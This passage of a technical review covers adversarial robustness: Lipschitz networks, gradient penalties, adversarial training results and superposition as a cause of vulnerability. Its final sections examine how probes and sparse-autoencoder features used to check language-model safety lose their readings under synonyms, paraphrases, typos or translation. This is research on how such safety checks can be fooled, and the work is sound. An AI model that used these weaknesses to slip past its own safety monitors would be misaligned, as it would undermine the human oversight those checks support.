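Some methods strictly limit a network's weights instead of penalizing them. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. Such a network is called 1-Lipschitz, and its margins give a guaranteed minimum distance that each image must move before its classification can change. *LiST* (2026) explains that a network's true robust accuracy is at least the share of images it classifies correctly with a guarantee, and at most its accuracy under an attack.

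One way to build such a layer is with an orthogonal weight matrix, which rotates or reflects the activity without stretching it because all its singular values are 1. The matrix limits sensitivity because it doesn't amplify changes in the activity, and it preserves the activity's eigenspectrum and number of dimensions. The network's nonlinear or pooling steps may still discard some dimensions.

These networks had long been hard to scale. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with 1 to 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. For image changes with a total length of 1, these versions had guaranteed robust accuracy up to 8% higher than earlier Lipschitz networks. The researchers also report the best results so far for this type of guarantee on three smaller image datasets, including for accuracy on unaltered images.

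### Penalizing the gradient directly

Researchers have penalized input gradients since at least 1992, when Drucker and LeCun did so to improve generalization. In *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), Finlay and Oberman reported that the method was comparable to adversarial training. They also found that a stronger penalty made the network more robust but less accurate. But according to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, no earlier gradient penalty had been competitive on ImageNet.

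Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalized the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient across all pixels. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the greatest increase in loss is approximately ε times this sum, as long as the gradient stays nearly constant. The penalty therefore estimates, without the need to create an adversarial image, how much an attack could increase the loss.

They tested it on a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, and used AutoAttack to measure robustness:

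| Training | Unaltered images | Change of 1/255 per pixel | Change of 2/255 | Change of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty came close to adversarial training in robust accuracy and took about 63% as long per batch. The gap widened with larger attacks, probably because a gradient measured at the original image gives less information about images further away. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 1.5 points.

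The gradient penalty's success depended heavily on the network's activation function. A ResNet-50 with ReLU units reached only 6.82% robust accuracy with the penalty. Replacing them with smooth GELU units raised this to 30.00%, compared with 32.64% for adversarial training on the same smooth network. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the network's gradient can change abruptly, which makes it hard to find weight changes that reduce the gradient during training. This may explain why earlier researchers had less success with similar penalties.

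In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rewarded the network for aligning its gradients with the edges in an image, without directly penalizing their size. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 35.02%. The gradients may have become smaller as a side effect, but the result suggests that robustness also depends on which parts of an image a network is sensitive to.

### Where adversarial training stands

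Adversarial training still gives the best results on the standard benchmarks. Bunzel analysed RobustBench, a public catalogue of robust image classifiers that uses AutoAttack, in July 2026. The most robust models were these:

| Dataset | Permitted change | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
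| CIFAR-10 | Total length of 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest model in the catalogue dates from 2024. The four leading models all use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features around their averages. Discarding some detail after adversarial training made these networks a little more robust.

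How much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images depends on the task. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, where the leading robust model is more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 17.88 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but only 8.52 points less than ordinary models of the same architecture.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary update. Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 500 million images, most of them generated by another AI model. The same architecture with MeanSparse now ranks first on the CIFAR-10 benchmark for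 changes of 8/255 per pixel.

With the same amount of computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% using 79 million parameters, about one percentage point more than an earlier network with 267 million. They trained the smaller network on more images. Robustness may require many parameters, as Bubeck and Sellke's theory suggests, but past a certain size, using computing power to train on more data helped more than adding parameters.

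Bartoldson and colleagues used results from many networks to predict that, with further scaling, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance with their methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

The predicted ceiling may be due partly to the test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network had misclassified, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. The human sample is very small, but the result suggests that some of the remaining errors are reasonable answers to images that the attack has changed too much.

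None of these penalties has matched adversarial training under AutoAttack. The gradient penalty came closest, with 51.58% accuracy on ImageNet against 56.12% for adversarial training. Nassar, Gerum and Yang tested the penalties on activity variances and hidden weights with other attacks, so those scores are not comparable.

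## Packing in more features than dimensions

Robust accuracy does not show how many features a network represents. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features then overlap, and an attacker can activate one by slightly changing many others. If this overlap is a major cause of adversarial errors, a network may have to give up features to become robust, even if it keeps all its dimensions.

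### How superposition works

Suppose an image classifier has one direction in its activity space for fur and another for wheels. If the directions are at right angles, a later layer can measure either feature with a dot product and pick up nothing from the other. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can represent more than m features by using overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readouts of the features that overlap with it change too.

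The overlap of two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors. For directions 80 degrees apart, it is 0.17, so a feature with strength 1 along one direction adds 0.17 to the readout of the feature along the other. A later layer can filter out such a small signal if few features are active at once. Many features are sparse, meaning they are rarely active. Most pictures, for example, contain no wheels. The possible gain in capacity is large because the number of directions that are all nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, m.

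The toy model of Elhage and colleagues takes a list of n feature values, x, compresses it into m numbers and tries to recover the original list. Its output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction, so WᵀW contains the overlaps of all pairs of features. The vector b adds a constant to each readout, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

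With five features and two dimensions, the solution depends on how sparse the features are. When the features are always active, the network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. At a sparsity of 80%, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

Opposite directions have an overlap of −1. If only one feature of the pair is active, the other's readout is negative and ReLU turns it into zero, so the interference does no harm. The arrangement fails only when both features are active, which happens for 1% of inputs at a sparsity of 90%. Without ReLU, the network could not discard the negative readout and would gain nothing from superposition. The network can also make b slightly negative to cancel the weak false activations that small positive overlaps cause.

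This works for interference that arises by chance. An attacker can choose the input so that many weak interferences add up.

### The price of extra features

Suppose a network represents k features by directions of length 1, spread evenly over m dimensions. Before the constant and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is the sum of all the feature values, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with feature i. An attacker can change the feature values by any amounts whose squares add up to ε². The greatest effect on the readout follows in three steps:

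1. The readout changes by the sum of the attacker's changes, each multiplied by the matching overlap. The best attack makes every change proportional to its overlap. The readout then moves by ε times the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps.
2. A squared overlap is the part of one direction's squared length that lies along feature i. The k directions have a total squared length of k. Because they are spread evenly over m dimensions, k/m of this total lies along any one direction, so the squared overlaps add up to k/m.
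3. The attacker can therefore move the readout by ε√(k/m).

Here is the result for a network with 20 dimensions and 100 features to choose from.

| Features represented | Features per dimension | Greatest change in a readout | Features left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | ε | 80 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.41ε | 60 |
| 60 | 3 | 1.73ε | 40 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.24ε | 0 |

With all 100 features, the squared overlaps add up to 5. The feature's overlap with itself accounts for 1 and the other 99 overlaps account for the remaining 4, so a typical overlap is only about 0.2. A random change of length ε typically moves the readout by 0.22ε, a tenth as much as the best attack. A network can therefore seem robust to interference when the input changes are random, yet still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones.

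Elhage and colleagues define a feature's dimensionality as its squared length divided by this same sum of squared overlaps. For evenly spread features of length 1, this equals m/k. A feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2, and one in a pentagon has 2/5.

The calculation leaves out the ReLU and assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately. With an image, however, the attacker can only change pixels, and one pixel may affect many features.

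### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. This matches the derivation if vulnerability is measured as squared error, which the models minimize, because squaring √(k/m) gives k/m. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks reached 80% of the input length. The team was reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

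In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied the question in more detail by training 30 networks to compress 100 equally important features into 20 dimensions. Each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time in the training data. Sparser data produced more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. When they repeated Elhage and colleagues' attack, which targets one output at a time, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

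The one exception came with an ordinary gradient attack, where vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs, even though there were more features per dimension than before. The √(k/m) formula does not predict this drop, and Gorton and Lewis do not explain it. One possible reason is that raising a feature in an opposite pair can only lower its partner's readout, and ReLU removes negative readouts.

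Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which could itself affect vulnerability. Adversarial training avoids this problem by allowing a comparison at the same sparsity. Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. In the example they show, the average interference between features was about half as large.

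The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conclude that robustness probably depends on how the overlaps between features are arranged, as well as on the number of features.

### An indirect test on ResNet-18

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis needed an indirect measure of superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on the outputs of the four main stages of ResNet-18 classifiers, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet with attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features (8, 16 or 32), the autoencoders reproduced the activity of the more robust classifiers more accurately.

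Gorton and Lewis argue that autoencoders reconstruct activity less accurately when more features overlap, so a lower error suggests less superposition. They write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. But a steeper eigenspectrum could also lower it, and Kong and colleagues found slightly steeper spectra in adversarially trained ResNets. If nearly all of a layer's activity lies in eight dimensions, eight active features can reproduce nearly all of it, given a dictionary with both directions along each axis. This is true whether the network packs ten or ten thousand features into those dimensions. The lower error may therefore reflect fewer effective dimensions rather than less overlap.

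They also counted the active dictionary features. In the last stage, an average of 126 were active for ordinary images and 351 for images altered by a multi-step attack. We would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many features slightly. However, a dictionary fitted to ordinary activity might need extra features to describe any unusual activity. In addition, a single-step attack raised the count only to 128.

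These experiments did not change superposition in a real classifier and then measure the classifier's robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do so.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

In a small enough network, we can tell from the overlaps exactly which input changes will be most damaging. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task in which each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of k classes. The correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m numbers and then scores each class.

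Because the rule is known, the team could recalculate the correct answer after every attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct answer did not. This avoids a problem with photographs, where a large change can also change the correct answer.

The network scores each class using a direction. The best attack from one class to another changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the two classes' directions. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the changes found by a multi-step gradient attack. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random changes it was about 0.

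The match alone does not show that superposition is responsible, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, even one with all its features at right angles. Two further experiments are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. When the team kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

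The theory also offers an explanation for transfer, which is when an attack designed for one network fools another. Rotating all of a network's feature directions together leaves their overlaps the same, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by training networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data:

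| Which classes' inputs tend to be active together | Similarity of the overlaps between networks | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours around a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarities are for six classes in two dimensions. Correlations in the data limit which arrangements work well, so networks trained separately on the ring data ended up with nearly the same arrangement.

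### More features hurt, but more dimensions help

Stevinson and colleagues also varied the number of features and the number of dimensions separately. The table gives robust accuracy for attacks of the same size.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

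In this experiment, adding classes made both networks less robust. With two or more classes per dimension, the wider network was more robust than the narrower one at the same ratio of classes to dimensions. It could also be more robust while representing more classes, getting 87.2% right with ten classes in five dimensions while the narrower network got 31.0% with six classes in two.

The √(k/m) formula cannot explain the benefit of width, because it gives the same sensitivity whenever k/m is the same. Robustness also depends on how far apart the network places the classes, as in the bound that Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived.

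Suppose only one input is active, with a strength of 1, and the closest other class is at an angle θ. The correct class leads by 1 − cos θ. The attacker can reduce this lead by at most 2 sin(θ/2)·√(k/m) per unit of change. Dividing the lead by this rate gives the smallest change that reaches the other class:

sin(θ/2)·√(m/k)

Eight evenly spaced directions in a plane are 45 degrees apart, so the smallest change is 0.19. Twenty directions in five dimensions also give four classes per dimension, but the extra dimensions leave enough room that the directions can be at least 60 degrees apart, which makes the smallest change at least 0.25.

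This also fits the first column of results in the table. With one class per dimension, all the angles can be 90 degrees in either network, so extra width doesn't help. The wider network did slightly worse there, perhaps because it had five classes to choose from instead of two.

### The same pattern in vision transformers

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They examined how attacks affected the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for horses and raised the score for ships.

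The overlaps between the class directions predict these side effects. The table shows how well the predictions matched the measured effects, along with the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255.

| Dimensions per class | Correlation, CIFAR-10 | Correlation, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
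| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The narrower the layer, the better the overlaps predicted the side effects. ResNet-50 and a third type of network showed the same trend.

The last column is less favourable to the theory. With one dimension for each class, the average overlap in the CIFAR-10 networks fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack barely improved. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that the reduced capacity of a narrow layer does not alone explain the networks' vulnerability, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did fall as the layer narrowed. But removing most of the overlap in one layer was not enough to make these networks robust. Earlier layers may still have had superposition, or the attacks may have used some other weakness.

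The paper's conclusion allows for this. It describes superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary.

### Which features does a robust network drop?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered an older explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They attributed adversarial examples to the features themselves, specifically to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the class well but are brittle and make no sense to people. The thousands of weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' invented task are non-robust features.

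*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) summarizes two experiments behind this idea. In one, networks trained only on adversarial images, each labelled with the class the attack had aimed for, still classified ordinary images well. Those labels would have looked wrong to a person, so the networks must have learned something useful from the alterations. In the other, removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable to attack but also less accurate on ordinary images.

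*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues tested the usefulness of features only in supervised image classification, where a network learns from labelled examples. It proposes that a feature is truly useful only if it also produces good representations under other methods of learning.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If non-robust features are the cause, a network can be vulnerable even when all its features are at right angles, because an attacker can change the brittle patterns directly. If superposition is the cause, an attacker may still find it easy to activate a feature through others when it is hard to change directly. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle depending on how the network represents it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial images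 because the alterations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with each other. Both causes could operate in the same network.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions at four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90. Thirty "robust" features had values of up to 6, and seventy "non-robust" ones had values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the models drop exactly the seventy non-robust features every time, whereas ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

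On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features worth representing. The surviving networks still represent 30 features in 20 dimensions, or 1.5 per dimension instead of 5. If the features were evenly spread, the largest change in a readout would fall from 2.24ε to 1.22ε.

But the experiment almost guarantees this result. The attack could change the input by 10% of its average length, or about 0.9 at a sparsity of 0.90. That is more than four times the largest value a non-robust feature could take, so the attack could erase any such feature or add one that was absent. A network trained under this attack gains little from representing these features, whatever their overlaps. The result shows that the two explanations are compatible, but not which features a real classifier would lose. Elimadi also found that adversarial training dropped more features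 when all 100 had the same range, and this finding did not depend on the choice of amplitudes.

### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training sometimes increases the number of features. This suggests that superposition is not the whole explanation, because if it were, adversarial training should always reduce the number.

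They counted features with sparse autoencoders, giving less weight to those that contribute little activity. They calculated each dictionary feature's share of the total activation, then took the entropy of these shares. If four features have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and the number of effective features is 2^1.75, or about 3.4. Four equal shares would give 4. Their measure of superposition is the number of effective features divided by the number of units.

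The effect of adversarial training depended on how hard the task was relative to the network's size. The number of effective features as much as doubled on two-class tasks but fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. On MNIST digits, single-layer networks with only 8 units always lost features, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Making the network a quarter as wide eliminated the gain in the deepest layers.

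According to Bereska and colleagues, a network with plenty of capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, but one with scarce capacity has to drop some features. This difference could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet-18 networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet rather than the ten of CIFAR-10.

The two studies also used different measures. Reconstruction error depends on how hard the activity is to reconstruct, while the entropy measure depends on how evenly the activity is spread across the dictionary features. Neither measures the angles between features directly. Bereska and colleagues report feature counts relative to those of ordinary networks, so a wide layer could double its count, still have fewer features than units, and keep them all at right angles. The results therefore contradict the claim that robustness always reduces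 the number of features, but they don't rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability.

Some findings don't fit clearly into either regime. On three-class tasks, weak adversarial training tended to add features and strong training tended to remove them. Some networks had fewer features on two-class tasks than on three-class ones. The counts also depend on the dictionary size and autoencoder settings, and the team recommends using them only for comparisons.

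### Why the eigenspectrum cannot measure interference

A network with 20 features at right angles in 20 dimensions has a flat eigenspectrum if the features are independent and equally variable. So does a network with 100 such features spread evenly over 20 dimensions. Both have an exponent of 0 and a participation ratio of 20, but an attacker can move a readout 2.24 times as far in the second network. The covariance matrix of 20 units has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, however many features the units represent. Bereska and colleagues encountered this limit when they tried to use eigenvalues to identify dictionary features that always occur together.

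Even when the number of features is known, the eigenspectrum does not determine their directions. Stevinson and colleagues describe two networks that each represent three classes in two dimensions. In both, the directions for the first two classes are at right angles. In one network the third direction lies halfway between them, and in the other it lies halfway between the first and the opposite of the second. If the three features are independent and have a variance of 1, both networks have the same eigenvalues, 2 and 1.

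The two networks have the same spectrum because their overlaps have the same sizes, but the best attack from class 1 to class 2 differs because one overlap has the opposite sign. In the first network, the attack leaves the third input alone and changes the difference between the two scores by 1.41ε. In the second, it changes the third input more than either of the others, and the difference changes by 2ε.

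The spectrum does determine the average interference in one special case, when k independent features have the same variance and directions of length 1. A feature's squared overlaps with all k features, including itself, then add up on average to k divided by the participation ratio. This is because the eigenvalues, in units of that variance, add up to k, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself.

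For 2,000 such features in 1,000 dimensions, a flat spectrum gives an average of 2. A spectrum with an exponent of 1, which has a participation ratio of about 34, gives an average of about 59. The largest change in a typical readout rises from 1.4ε to about 7.7ε. A network that has to keep all its features would therefore become more robust by using more effective dimensions, whereas the smoothness theorem favours a steeper spectrum.

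An experiment by Stevinson and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained vision transformers without a narrow layer on CIFAR-10 and increased the weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. As it increased, the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They did not report whether these networks also became easier to fool.

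A steep spectrum can also occur without interference. If 1,000 features are at right angles to each other and their variances fall as 1/n, they do not interfere, but the exponent is 1 and the participation ratio is again about 34. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to know the directions of the individual features, which cannot be recovered from the eigenspectrum.

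## What this implies for features used to check safety

To check whether a language model is safe, researchers can examine its internal activity as well as its answers. They look for a direction in that activity that tracks, for example, whether a request is harmful or an answer is dishonest. One method is to train a linear probe on examples that people have labelled. The probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's activity and compares it with a threshold. Another method is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without labels, look at the texts that activate each of its features most strongly, and name the feature after what those texts have in common.

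Either kind of reading is useful only if it stays the same when the input changes in ways that don't matter. A harmful request is still harmful when the user adds a comma or replaces a word with a synonym. In practice, a safety reading's usefulness depends on how much the input can change before the reading does.

### How far an input must move to flip a reading

No input change smaller than M/(wL) can flip a probe's reading, where M is the distance between the probe's score for the original input and its threshold, w is the length of the probe's weight vector, and L is the network's greatest sensitivity anywhere near that input. This is the bound that Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan derived for classifiers, with a threshold in place of a rival class.

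Here is what might happen to a probe if training halves the network's sensitivity.

| | Margin M | Weight length w | Sensitivity L | Smallest change that could flip the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| After, if the margin shrinks by a quarter | 1.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.3 |
| After, if the margin shrinks by 60% | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 0.16 |

L is a property of the network, so reducing it could help every probe, including probes nobody has trained yet. But the margin depends on the concept, so the same training can make probes more reliable for one concept and less reliable for another.

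SAE features have a further weakness. A common type of SAE, the TopK SAE, scores every feature in its dictionary, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. An active feature's margin is therefore its lead over the highest-scoring inactive feature, and the weakest active feature drops out as soon as an inactive one outscores it. If two features have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, the difference between those vectors has length √2. With L = 10, a lead of 0.02 is then guaranteed to survive only changes smaller than about 0.0014.

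### One synonym

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how a very mild change of wording affects the features of existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each short text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and the team counted how many of the original text's most active features were still among the most active.

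On average, between 66% and 73% were. The share was slightly lower for larger dictionaries, at 71.5% for a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 16,000 features and 68.7% for one with 131,000.

The team also tracked the five most active and five least active features for each text. Substituting synonyms never switched off a strong feature or switched on a weak one. This fits the margin argument, since these features are the furthest from the cutoff, although some of the weak ones may be dead, meaning no input activates them. A safety check that relies on a strongly active feature is therefore much less vulnerable to synonym substitutions than one that relies on the whole list.

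Losing a feature is not always an error, because some SAE features track spelling, capital letters or punctuation and should change when the word does. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that such features are common among those that fail to reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Features that do reappear are more likely to describe how words function in context, and the share of them with a perfect score on a test of their descriptions was about 4.5 times as large. Retraining the SAE could therefore help filter out features that only look meaningful, but a feature that reappears may still not survive a paraphrase.

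### Features that miss similar texts

A feature can have a clear meaning and still fail to respond to many of the texts it should. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for harmful requests. If the feature responds to only some harmful requests, studying it shows only how the model handles those requests.

Researchers tested a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 texts that activated it and asked for ten more like them. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were good examples, human raters assessed 62 that had failed to activate their feature. The raters judged 79% of these indistinguishable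 from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

Only about 6% of the interpretable features were this unreliable, but the test left out the features most likely to fail. Tian and colleagues had dropped any feature with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens (words or parts of words) of text, and any feature that often stopped responding when they shortened its examples.

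Feature absorption, like a thin margin, can cause a feature to miss what it should detect. Tian and colleagues describe how a general feature such as "math" stays inactive because a more specific one such as "algebra" has taken its place. A feature for harmful requests could likewise stay inactive when a feature for one particular kind of harm is active.

### Crowding at the cutoff

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for the margin argument in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and measured how often a feature that was active for a text stayed active for a paraphrase. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from the cutoff.

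Rare features, which are active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, were the least stable. A feature for dangerous requests would probably be rare in ordinary use. The team varied the number of features the SAE keeps (k) separately from the size of its dictionary:

| Features kept (k) | Rare features that survive a paraphrase | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
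| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

In a near-tie, the scores of the last feature kept and the first one rejected differ by less than 0.01. Quadrupling the dictionary size barely changed the survival rate. Keeping more features also made the SAE's reconstruction more accurate, so someone who chose an SAE for its low error would tend to pick one with less reliable rare features.

The team tried to widen the gap at the cutoff during training. This halved the share of near-ties, but the reconstruction error quadrupled and rare features became even less stable, surviving 43% of the time instead of 58%. One possible reason is that training widened the gaps by enlarging the weights, since multiplying M and w by the same number leaves M/(wL) unchanged. This is only a guess, because Huang and colleagues don't report the size of the weights.

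A more targeted penalty worked better. It pushed each feature that was active for a text above the competing features that could replace it in the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, the survival rate of rare features rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error, but the repaired SAE still lost nearly half of its rare features. The same penalty raised the survival rate by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered it by 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B, which is within the variation between training runs.

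Models differ greatly in how stable their rare features are. In Qwen's wide SAE, 93% of rare features survived a paraphrase, although near-ties occurred in 74% of texts. Different SAEs score features on different scales, so a gap of 0.01 in one isn't comparable with the same gap in another. Huang and colleagues averaged activity over all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, and a feature read at a single token may behave differently.

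Choosing features using many examples helps. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) looked for features of personality traits using 500 pairs of texts per trait, then repeated the analysis after another model had paraphrased all the texts. The chosen features still separated texts that showed a trait from texts that didn't. The feature for conscientiousness was active in 349 texts with the trait and 20 without it. But the feature for openness was active in 208 and 113, a difference that is detectable between groups but too small for judging a single text.

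### Probes on the raw activity

Linear probes do not have a crowded cutoff, and in Li and colleagues' study they were much more stable than the SAE's features. The team trained probes to detect whether a text was harmful, expressed a positive opinion, was about business or was about the arts. Even when the team changed a word specifically to disturb the SAE's features, the probes missed at most 4.5 percentage points more texts than before, so the information was still in the model's activity after the SAE's list of features had changed.

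Part of this difference comes from how researchers count lost features. If a feature's score falls slightly below the cutoff, the SAE outputs zero and the feature counts as lost, even though its score before the cutoff is applied has dropped only a little.

Probes for truth are more fragile. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on true and false statements after adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging the words, or translating the text into French and Spanish. It scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On simple, unaltered statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. The score fell as the model assigned lower probability to the altered text.

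Earlier researchers had often trained a probe on one kind of text and tested it on another, which can't show whether the probe or the model's representation is brittle. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text, and these still did worse. They conclude that the representation itself is brittle. The decline was just as steep for questions that the model answered correctly, so correct answers did not indicate a stable representation. Larger models weren't more robust either. With one type of probe, the decline was more than 20 times as steep in Llama 3.1 70B as in Gemma 3 4B.

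There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Heavy typos can destroy information, since a misspelt name may no longer identify anyone. The probes also read activity only at the last token of a statement, and rearranging the words can change which token that is. A model might still represent the statement as true at another position.

Translation is a cleaner test, but the evidence is mixed. It lowered the scores in Haller and colleagues' study even though the translated text was no harder for the model to predict. But *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), which tested probes for relations between things, found smaller effects from translating only the query. In Llama 3.1, Italian lowered the score by 6.7 points and the other languages made little difference. In Gemma 2, Spanish and Italian lowered it by 12.5 points on average.

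These results suggest that a feature's robustness depends as much on the concept it represents as on the method used to detect it. Many words in a business text indicate its topic, so changing one leaves most of the evidence, but whether a statement is true may depend on a single name or date. Detecting dishonesty is harder still, because Haller and colleagues' probes detect whether a statement is true, and a model can make a false statement without being dishonest.

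### Adversarial training in a language model

If lower sensitivity makes readings more stable, adversarial training should help. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) examines how this training affects the features of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model. Elimadi trained one version normally and six adversarially, all starting from the same copy and using the same billion tokens of web text. The attack shifted the embeddings, the vectors that represent words, by at most 5% to 10% of their average length, without changing the words themselves. It raised the loss of the most robust version by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the normally trained one.

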